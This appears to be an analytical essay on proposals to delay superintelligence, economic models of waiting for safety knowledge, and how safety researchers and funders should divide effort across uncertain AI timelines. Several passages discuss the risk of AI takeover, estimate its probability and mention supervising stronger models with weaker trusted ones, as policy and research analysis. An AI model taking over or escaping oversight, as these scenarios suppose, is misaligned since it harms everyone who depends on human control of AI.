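The last column of the table estimates the total time each proposal would give researchers. AI 2040 assumes that without a delay, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. If that means the end of the year, researchers have about four years left as of December 2026, and the column adds each proposed delay to those four years.

| Proposal | Delay | Who would have to act | What safety work should achieve | Total time for research |
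|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Plan D | Almost none | A small team inside a company | A plausibly safe handover to AI | About 4 years |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | 2–9 months | The leading company | A quick, imperfect handover to AI | 4.2–4.8 years |
| Amodei, September 2026 | 1–2 years | AI companies, with help from governments | Keep up with AI progress | 5–6 years |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | 1–3 years | The US government | As much as a focused effort can finish | 5–7 years |
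| Greenblatt, Plan A | About 10 years | Many countries | Extensive work during a slow increase in capability | About 14 years |
| AI Futures Project, AI 2040 | About 10 years | The United States and China, then other countries | AI that people can trust with important decisions | About 14 years |
| Scher and colleagues | As long as necessary, potentially decades | The United States, China and nearly all other countries | Broad agreement that methods work for superintelligence | 24 years or more, if the halt lasts at least 20 |

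The table shows how quickly safety methods would have to mature for each proposal's delay to be long enough. If they need six years, two extra years would be enough, and a ten-year delay would be eight years longer than necessary. If they need ten, the delay Amodei asks for would be too short, but the one in AI 2040 would be more than long enough. If the research involves 25 years of steps that must be done in order, as in Soares's model, the only sufficient proposal in the table would be a halt of more than twenty years.

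Faster research would change these totals. If AI made safety research three times as fast during the delay, Amodei's two years would count as six, for a total of ten. The ten years in AI 2040 would count as thirty, which would be enough even for Soares's chains if AI could speed up every step. Experiments that take a fixed amount of time would reduce the gain.

Estimates of takeover risk don't help much in choosing between the proposals. With roughly ten years of extra time, Greenblatt puts the risk at 7% and Kokotajlo puts it at 15%, about twice as high. One critic of Amodei guessed that the risk would be around 20% if Anthropic had a three-month lead, and substantially lower if it had two or three years and spent them well. They all think more time would help, but none of them has a way to measure how much.

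The supporter of AI 2040 who described the wargames said that his group was also trying to survey people it respects on how the chance of solving alignment changes with the number of extra years. The answers would be opinions from people the group chose, but they could show whether those people expect most of the benefit in the first two years or in the eight after that. The difference matters a great deal to a government deciding whether it needs China's agreement.

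## What do economic models say about waiting for safety knowledge?

Economic models compare the benefits society gives up in each year of delay with what it gains by waiting. They differ on whether time alone can reveal if a technology is dangerous or people can find out only by using it, and on whether waiting lets safety researchers reduce the danger. Most of these models cover the adoption or launch of AI but not the training of new systems, so they apply only indirectly to a pause in training.

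### When time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy in which every sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, sectors that have adopted it will want to switch back, but some will be unable to. The more capable the technology has become, the more harm it does.

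Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is good news. If μ₀ is the initial probability of a disaster and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the probability after t quiet years is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

In their example, the initial probability of a disaster, μ₀, is 20%, and a disaster that does happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty.

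A sector should adopt the technology when

G > μ × λ × η × L,

where G is this year's gain from switching, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the loss if it were stuck. Suppose that η is 50%, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. After twenty years, the gain from switching is about 13% of what the sector would produce with the old technology. In a sector where the damage would just cancel out the new technology's output, the expected loss is 11%, so it should switch. Where the damage would be three times the output, the expected loss is 44%, so that sector should wait. Adoption therefore spreads from the safest uses to the most dangerous ones, and takes about 40 years.

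If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, because the possible damage also grows faster. With the model's discount rate of 4%, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% is worth $71 today, whereas damage that grows by 3.8% is worth $500. Short delays also sacrifice little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

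The model works only if growth stays below the discount rate, because the sums would otherwise be infinite. It therefore cannot handle the growth of 100% or more a year that the AI Futures Project imagines. The 60-year figure comes from a case where growth is very close to the discount rate.

Its advice about companies depends less on exact numbers. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, and the most harmful uses may be among the first. Governments could correct this with a different tax for each sector. If that is too difficult, they could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a better record.

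Acemoglu and Lensman's model contains no safety research, so waiting reveals whether the technology is dangerous but does not make it safer. The model also assumes, for simplicity, that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology.

### When people learn only by using the technology

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's version "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm shows up only if people use AI.

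His model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The more people use harmful AI in the first period, the more likely they are to notice the harm, and if everyone uses it they are certain to. Let β be the weight people give to the second period. If they can easily stop using AI, they should adopt it fully at once when the probability of harm is below

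(1 + β)b / (d + βb).

(Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own equations give a plus.)

Suppose that b is 1, d is 4 and β is 0.9. Without any learning, people should use AI only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If they learn by using it, the limit rises to 39%. At a probability of 28%, full use in the first period has an expected loss of 0.12. But there is a 72% chance that AI proves harmless and people can keep using it, and that chance is worth 0.65 today. If laboratory tests could settle the question in the same time, people would have no reason to accept the loss.

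The table shows how much of the possible use people should allow in the first period, given these numbers and the assumption that laboratory tests always detect harm.

| How people learn | Probability of harm | If they can switch back | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By using AI | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| By using AI | 28% | 100% | 42% |
| In the laboratory | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | 28% | 0% | 0% |

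In the 28% case, if people can switch back, learning from use is enough to change the advice from no use to full use. If they cannot switch back, it makes an optimistic government more cautious and a pessimistic one willing to try some AI.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as they often do for medicines, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, Gans considers misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers hard to assess without real-world use. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small experiments that reveal harm while people can still limit it.

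This is good advice for schools and offices but not for a system that might kill everyone, because if it did, there would be no second period in which to apply the lesson. Gans mostly has less extreme harms in mind. His argument is also weaker against a pause in training, which would leave existing models in use. Learning by doing is safer if governments preserve the ability to switch back, for example by requiring a hospital to keep a working alternative to its AI system.

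### Trading growth for a risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by g each year but has a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v(c),

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States this is about 6, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If AI brings growth of 10%, a yearly risk of 1% is worth taking, since 10 is more than 6. A risk of 2% is not, since 10 is less than 12.

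As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, so they should eventually stop taking the risk. How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

In the model, how long people should use AI depends heavily on γ. With a yearly extinction risk of 1% and γ at 1, they should use it for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%.

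Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people start using AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for different benefits. A "singularity" here means consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Singularity | Singularity and 200-year lives |
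|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption can make people only slightly better off, so it justifies little risk. Longer lives justify much more risk, because people are trading one risk of death for another.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cutoff. For a singularity with γ at 2, Jones's lower discount rate reduces the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. If lifespans double, the lower rate raises it from 30% to 91%. Jones adds up the welfare of all future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction but would also benefit from longer lives. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths would accept less risk.

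Jones says that the yearly risks in his first model are "completely made up". He also leaves out the possibility that a delay would make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses. In August 2025, he reported that an error in his code had affected the results, and that after he corrected it, pausing was best in some cases where it had not been before.

### Does faster growth make society safer?

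In Jones's model, richer people take fewer risks with their lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell's *Existential Risk and Growth* uses a similar idea to argue that faster technological progress can reduce the total risk of an existential catastrophe. According to Acemoglu and Lensman's summary of the first version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020, the risk rises with consumption until society moves enough research into safety, and then falls.

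One reason to speed up is that society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose that it must pass through a period that would normally last T years, with a yearly risk h. If it moves k times as fast, the total risk is

1 − e^(−hT/k).

A risk of 1% a year for 50 years gives a total risk of 39%. At twice the speed, the period lasts 25 years and the total risk falls to 22%.

The other reason is that richer societies spend more on safety. Extra consumption matters less to them, and they have a better future to protect, so they are willing to give up more for safety. Faster growth makes this happen sooner.

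This second benefit disappears if governments and companies don't pay for safety. A company may ignore harm to other people, and a government may hope that other countries will pay for protection. The risk then stays high as society gets richer, and faster progress exposes people to the most dangerous technologies for longer.

Slow regulation can also reverse the first benefit. Suppose ten dangerous technologies arrive at five-year intervals, and each carries a risk of 1% a year until regulators make it safe. Regulators need five years for each technology and can work on only one at a time. Only one technology is then unsafe at any time, and the total risk is again 39%. If the technologies arrive twice as fast but regulators do not speed up, a queue forms. The last technology stays unsafe for more than 27 years, and the total risk rises to 80%.

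Acceleration also does not reduce a risk that comes from taking a step rather than from the time spent afterwards. The first launch of a superintelligent system may carry such a risk, and rushing could make the launch more dangerous.

It also matters whether the whole economy speeds up or only AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly, faster AI development could produce dangerous systems years before it makes most people much richer. The argument for general economic growth is therefore a weak argument for racing to build stronger AI.

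### When should people stop waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, leaving out future generations. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. Around 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. A launch would then increase life expectancy if the risk of extinction, p, satisfied

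(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical promise. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The calculation changes if people can wait for safety research. Let p(t) be the risk of a launch after t years, S the stake (everything a catastrophe would destroy), and c the cost of each year of waiting. The total expected loss is

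c × t + S × p(t).

Another year of waiting reduces this loss as long as

S × (the yearly fall in p) > c.

For example, suppose that launching superintelligence would risk the lives of the 8.2 billion people alive today, and that it would prevent 62 million deaths a year. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more than about 0.76 percentage points a year. Even if a launch would be very dangerous now, waiting is useless if the danger is not falling.

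Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, so that p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r the rate of improvement. The yearly fall gets smaller as the risk does, and at some point it no longer justifies the cost. In terms of life expectancy, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ the rate with it (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately. The formula gives these waiting times:

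| Share of the risk removed each year | Wait if the risk is 20% today | Wait if it is 50% | Wait if it is 80% | Risk at launch, if people wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 5% | None | 9 years | 18 years | 32% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The longest waits come when safety improves steadily but slowly. The work is soon done if safety improves very quickly, and waiting usually achieves too little if it hardly improves. Giving less weight to the distant future makes the 1,400-year lives less attractive, which can lengthen the wait. With a 3% discount rate, the wait for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from about nine years to eleven.

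A more detailed version of the model assumes that safety research speeds up once a system is ready to launch, because people can then test the system itself. Many of Bostrom's scenarios then favour reaching that point quickly and pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people can also test how dangerous the system is, the launch date should depend on the results, with an early launch if the system keeps passing and a longer wait if it keeps failing.

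The best launch date also differs between people. Someone old or seriously ill has more reason to want an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually shorten the wait. He does not recommend a particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, criticises Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the paper more mildly in *Import AI 445* (2026). He takes its message to be that a pause might make sense at the very end of AI's rapid growth but would be risky. Häggström's label is partly fair, because many of Bostrom's scenarios favour faster development before the final pause. But Bostrom also gives conditions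 under which people should wait for more than a decade.

Other readers noticed that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made reducing existential risk the main moral priority, at least from a viewpoint that includes future people. The paper's defenders answered that its title limits it to existing people, and that governments usually consider even fewer, since they care most about their own citizens. Even if governments do behave this way, that does not justify leaving out future generations. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he said he had originally planned to include them and that other important factors would affect the best date.

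Including them can change the answer a great deal. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching superintelligence with other risks to humanity that build up while people wait. If only humanity's survival matters, people should wait as long as the launch risk is falling faster than those other risks accumulate. Suppose the other risks come to 0.1% a year and superintelligence would remove them. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, people should wait about 38 years, until it is just under 1%. Bostrom's formula gives a wait of nine years, when the launch risk is 19%.

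Binder still found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. In the same example, if other risks were 0.5% a year, launching at a risk of about 4.5% would be justified. He also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole. Better safety techniques could persuade them to launch sooner, so sharing them may not always reduce the danger.

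Bostrom's figures are open to question even if only existing people count. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it is more than three times the rate implied by 170,000 deaths a day, because most people now alive will die later in life. With the lower rate of 0.76%, the wait in the example would be 20 years, and the risk at launch would be 6%. The right answer within his framework is probably between nine and 20 years, because the death rate would rise as the people waiting aged.

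### Which inputs lack evidence?

The stopping rule depends most on how much a year of safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. It can't be calculated from Chen and colleagues' results, because no one knows how to convert benchmark scores into a probability of extinction. Estimates of the present risk are personal judgements and vary widely.

The benefits are just as uncertain. There is no evidence about whether superintelligence would add 20 years to people's lives or more than a thousand. Economists can study how people trade money against ordinary risks of death, which gives some guidance about γ, but Jones has to extend the results to people who are 55 times richer. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% probability of disaster by taking the median expert estimate of existential risk from a survey, about 10%, and doubling it to include lesser harms. They acknowledge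 huge uncertainty about the values in their model.

The pattern of progress matters as well as its average speed. If safety research involves long chains like those in Soares's model, the risk might stay at 50% for 25 years and then fall to 5%. A government that looked only at last year's progress would stop waiting after the first year. It should instead compare the eventual 45-percentage-point fall in risk with the total loss from the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if each year of delay loses 0.76% of the value at stake, for a total of 19%, but not if each year loses 2.5%, for a total of 63%. To choose, the government would need to know in advance that the research was likely to succeed, and nobody can tell it that.

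Bostrom's formula also takes the speed of safety research as given, although governments and companies can fund more research. In the example where the risk starts at 50%, doubling the rate of improvement shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 7.5 and reduces the risk at launch from 19% to 10%. People who disagree about how long to wait could therefore still agree to spend more on safety research.

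## How should effort be divided when the timing is unknown?

People who agree to spend more on safety research still have to decide which date the research should aim at. Someone preparing for 2028 will choose different projects from someone preparing for 2045, and neither can find out in advance who is right.

Toby Ord's 2014 analysis favoured building capacity first. In *Broad Timelines*, which the research organisation Forethought published in March 2026, he argues that most people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines.

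### How wide the range is

Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He defines it loosely as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he called that arrival the deadline for alignment. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance at each end.

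One reason for such a wide range is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone who is confident of a narrow range has to assume that the others are wrong, although each of them could say the same. The other reason is that many forecasters who are known for a single date have wide ranges themselves. Ord's example is Kokotajlo's forecast, from early 2026, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, but the probabilities were spread over several US presidential terms:

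| Presidential term | Probability that this AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A government that planned only for the likeliest term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

Forecasters disagree partly because they define the event differently, so their disagreement exaggerates how uncertain the timing of any one event is. Readers made a similar complaint about Ord's definition, because AI could become able to take over years before or after it doubles the pace of science. Ord accepted that, but said that with a more precise milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, people would have to guess how it relates to the deadline for alignment. His conclusion still holds, because Kokotajlo gave an 80% interval of more than twenty years even though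 he used a single definition.

Like Cotton-Barratt, Ord worries that people will stop listening to warnings about AI if a predicted year passes quietly. He expects some of this in 2027, because many media outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. When a reader asked what to tell people instead of a single year, he suggested saying that leading forecasters cannot rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

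### Hedging and betting

When the timing is uncertain, people may be tempted to plan for whichever date is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not, because experts also consider that outcome credible. Waiting for better evidence is no safer. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will still be possible.

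He recommends hedging towards an early date, which means giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. But he suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date, neglecting the chance that they will have longer. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of what these specialists are working on.

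One reader disagreed about the specialists, arguing that they do too much alignment research and too little to slow AI down, even though alignment research is less likely to succeed if AI comes soon. He added that research on AI's other problems rarely explains how anyone would solve them in a couple of years. Specialists may therefore talk as if AI is close while doing work that depends on AI being further off.

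### When a slow project is worth the risk

Founding a research field, building an organisation, finishing a PhD and rising to a senior government job all take years. Suppose that such a project is worthless if transformative AI arrives before it pays off, and let F be the probability of that. The project then keeps a fraction 1 − F of its value, so it beats a quick alternative only if it would otherwise do more than

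1 / (1 − F)

times as much good.

Ord applies this reasoning to books, which he thinks need about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps 80% of its expected value and has to be at least 1.25 times as good as the quick alternative. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, a project that takes effect in January 2033 has a 63% chance of being too late, so it would have to be 2.7 times as good.

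Even the stricter test leaves room for ambitious projects. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Ord says a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, which matters little if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. He mentions Giving What We Can, a charity he launched with the philosopher Will MacAskill in 2009, which more than 10,000 people have since joined. He also recalls Allan Dafoe telling him ten years ago about "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Most new organisations and fields do not grow like this, so the comparison should use the average multiplier across failures as well as successes.

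Another advantage of quick work is that few people are doing it yet. Ord accepts that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses, without offering data, that a person whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

The deadline may also come before the AI does. A post from Multiplier proposes measuring timelines to when the most important decisions will be made. If, as an extreme case, those decisions came four years before the AI in Kokotajlo's forecast, a project that finishes in January 2029 would have a 63% chance of being too late instead of 28%.

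### Why some dates offer more leverage

Safety work can have more influence if advanced AI arrives on one date than on another, even when the two dates are equally likely. As his own timelines were getting shorter, Kokotajlo (2020) asked in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* whether people should lean towards early dates because fewer others would be working on safety by then. One reply added that safety researchers already knew, and sometimes worked for, the companies likely to build an early system, while a later one might come from a less sympathetic company or a national government.

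MacAskill and Mia Taylor gave the fullest analysis in a January 2026 Forethought note that they call rough. They consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely a current leading US company | Probably the US, possibly a new company or a government project, with a substantial chance of China | The US and China are about equally likely |
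| The world by then | Much like early 2026, with no binding international agreement on transformative AI | Has had about a decade to get used to AI at the level of early 2026 or above | Has long relied on AI throughout the economy |
| Progress afterwards | Rapid, and driven mostly by better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |

MacAskill and Taylor then distinguish two ways to improve the future. If p is the probability of avoiding an AI takeover and V is the value of the future if people avoid one, the expected value is p × V. Reducing the risk of takeover by Δp adds Δp × V. Raising the value of a future without takeover by ΔV, for example by preventing a coup that uses AI, adds p × ΔV.

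Preventing a takeover achieves less if the world then falls under a dictator. People who compare timelines often leave out V when they ask only where they can reduce the risk most.

### Guessing what the future is worth

MacAskill and Taylor measure V by the chance of reaching a nearly ideal future, which they assume requires avoiding four kinds of failure. Each row below gives the chance of avoiding one of them, given that people have avoided a takeover and the failures in the rows above. Taylor's estimate comes first and MacAskill's second.

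| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding serious failures to reflect on values or to reconcile them | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
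| All four | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 16% / 4.2% |

Taylor's reasoning for the top row shows how the estimates work. For 2027, she gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and thinks a tiny group would end up in control about half the time if it did. She gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining such an advantage, with a 22% risk of a coup. The total risk is

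0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.237,

or about 24%. For 2035 the American risk falls, because slower progress gives institutions more time to respond, but China is more likely to lead. The total is about 20%, so the two changes nearly cancel out.

Multiplying the rows gives a future worth about 30% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case by Taylor's estimates, and about 50% more by MacAskill's. According to the note, the 2035 case is also worth 55–90% more than the 2045 case. The 90% figure seems to be a mistake, because the note gives Taylor's total for 2045 as 0.14, but her four estimates multiply to 0.16. Using 0.16 lowers the figure to about 75%.

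MacAskill and Taylor say the 2027 case has lower value mainly because of the risk of extreme concentration of power. But in their numbers, the row for that risk accounts for less of the gap than the rows on values and reflection, though concentrated power could affect those too. Taylor calls her numbers for the values and reflection rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the reflection row. They expected later dates to look better from the start, and say they could easily have ranked the 2027 case first on another day. Their agreement that 2035 is best is therefore weak evidence, and the idea of including V in the calculation is more useful than their estimates of it.

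### Different advice for workers and funders

By MacAskill's estimates, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case adds 0.01 × 0.068 = 0.00068 to the expected value of the future. In the 2027 case, one point adds only 0.00044, so a reduction of about 1.5 points would be needed to do as much good as one point in the 2035 case. By Taylor's estimates, 1.3 points would be enough.

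This comparison leaves out how likely each date is. If the 2035 case is twice as likely as the 2027 case, the requirement doubles to between 2.6 and 3 points. If the 2027 case is twice as likely, it falls to about two thirds or three quarters of a point.

MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can meet the basic requirement of 1.3 to 1.5 points, because they can start immediately. If AI comes soon, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and there will be little time to train more.

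Funders face the opposite problem, since it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. MacAskill and Taylor say the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be two to six times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027. Slower progress might also leave a period when funders could hire large numbers of trustworthy AI researchers. However, governments and other donors would probably be spending more on safety by then, so fewer good opportunities might be left.

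They think work against takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years, and that direct workers should focus on the earlier part of that range and funders on the later part. They wrote this in January, when an arrival in 2027 was nearly two years away. It is now about a year away, so even direct workers who follow the advice should focus mostly on 2028 or later.

By contrast, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people who want to improve a future without takeover aim their work at dates more than ten years away. Such work matters only if people avoid a takeover. If the chance of avoiding one were 60% in the 2027 case and 85% in the 2045 case (invented numbers), the same improvement would be worth about 40% more in the later case. MacAskill and Taylor expect takeover to be less likely on longer timelines because there would be more safety research and developers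 would have longer to use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones. They see one serious reason to doubt this, which is that today's models may be unusually easy to align because they learn from human writing, and a later kind of AI might not learn that way.

### How the level of risk changes the answer

Later in 2026, Delaney's *What timelines to act on* listed nine considerations, four for focusing on shorter timelines and five for focusing on longer ones. Some have come up already, such as neglect and the need to do some work in sequence. In favor of shorter timelines, he adds that people can predict the near future better, so their plans are more likely to fit it. In favor of longer ones, he notes that many people who work on AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence later. Anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI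 may also prefer to prepare for its successors.

Two of Delaney's considerations favor different timelines, depending on how dangerous AI seems. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to lie in unusually short timelines, when nobody is ready, and should concentrate on those. But if catastrophe seems very likely, there may be almost no hope on short timelines, which is a reason to prepare for longer ones, where people have a chance of avoiding it.

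A simple model, which Delaney mentions, fits both views. It assumes that a given amount of work multiplies the odds of success by the same factor whatever they are now. If s is the probability of success, a little extra work then raises it in proportion to

s × (1 − s),

which is largest when s is 50%. With invented risks, the model gives these results:

| View | Risk if AI comes soon | Risk if it comes late | Effect of a little extra work |
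|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 30% | 5% | About 4 times as large if AI comes soon |
| Pessimist | 99% | 85% | About 13 times as large if AI comes late |

Two people who agree exactly on when AI will arrive could still be right to work on different cases if they disagree about how hard alignment is. Arguments about timelines may therefore hide that disagreement.

Delaney finds the reasons to focus on shorter timelines slightly stronger and tentatively suggests that people focus on the 30th percentile of their own forecast. That would be around 2029 for Kokotajlo, a year or so before his median, and between 2031 and his median of 2038 for Ord. Delaney calls this approach very simplistic, since in theory people should weigh the effect they would have at every possible date.

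### Can work for a later date wait?

Cotton-Barratt used the popular argument that we should prepare for early AI first because work for a late date can wait. Delaney calls this option value, because it is easier to switch to a longer plan if AI develops slowly than to a shorter one if it develops quickly.

Suppose AI will arrive in either 10 or 20 years, with equal probability, and 500 people work on safety the whole time. If they all work on the early case for the first ten years, they can spend the next ten on the late one, and each case gets 5,000 person-years. If they divide the first ten years equally between the two cases, the early case gets 2,500 person-years and the late one gets 7,500. Dividing the work equally at the start therefore favours the late case.

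This assumes that a year of work is equally useful whenever people do it. But a 15-year chain of research that starts in year 10 would finish five years too late. Postponing recruitment causes a similar problem. If recruitment would have made a field grow by 10–25% a year, a five-year delay leaves the field 1.6 to 3 times smaller than it would have been. Delaney makes an exception for community building for this reason, and MacAskill and Taylor also say that some work for long timelines has to start now.

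However, starting the research early may not take many people. The chains in Soares's model need only four researchers, less than 1% of the 500. Most of the other 496 could work on the early case. So the argument for putting the early case first holds for most research, but if everyone followed it, nobody would work on the few long projects that can't be sped up later. Building institutions and training recruits would take more people than the chains.

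One critic of Ord's essay gives another reason to prepare for the early case. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate its own research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also expects work for short timelines to be useful on longer ones, and rarely to do much harm. Much of it probably would still be useful, since better monitoring helps whenever dangerous AI arrives, and the researchers can move on to other problems.

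Assuming that AI will arrive soon can also do damage. Ord worries that companies will give up their principles to please whoever is in government, and that safety advocates will do the same to please whichever companies are ahead. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different people may be in charge, and the advocates will have lost credibility for nothing. Another reader pointed out that companies can use the belief that AI is coming soon to justify advancing its capabilities themselves.

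### Dividing the work between people

A community can prepare for several dates without each member preparing for all of them. Delaney thinks people in AI companies and key government jobs should focus on very short timelines, and school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the forecast. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord similarly wants somebody to cover each plausible period while individuals specialise. He thinks people can reasonably work towards one date, provided they don't treat it as certain and others prepare for different dates.

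Some projects make sense for only one of these periods. Ord told Wiblin that trying to build a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away. MacAskill and Taylor give the example of supporting candidates for state office, who could reach more powerful positions by 2035 or 2045 but not by 2027.

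The best division also depends on what other people are working on. Suppose the three cases in the Forethought note are equally likely and each doubling of the total work on a case reduces its takeover risk by the same number of points. The total work on each case should then be proportional to its V. By Taylor's estimates, 33% should go to the 2027 case, 43% to the 2035 case and 24% to the 2045 case. If the actual shares were 60%, 30% and 10%, an extra person would do the most good on the 2045 case, although it has the lowest V.

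These totals have to include work that other people will do later. That later work makes the 2045 case less neglected than it looks today, and counting it could easily change where the extra person should go.

Nobody seems to know how the safety community's effort is currently divided among timelines. Delaney suggests studying this, and one of his readers proposed a table rating each kind of work by its leverage on each timeline. Funders could start by recording when they expect each grant to produce results. If nearly all the dates fell before 2029, Ord's suspicion that specialists are betting on an early arrival would be much easier to believe.

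## How do governments and companies decide before safety methods are ready?

A government has to either restrict a particular AI system or allow it, whereas a funder can divide its grants between several possible dates. The government usually has to decide before there is much evidence, a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described in 1980.

### Easy to steer, hard to understand

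While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge as saying that by the time people see the need for change, it has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this happens because people adjust their behaviour to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it then obstruct attempts to control it.

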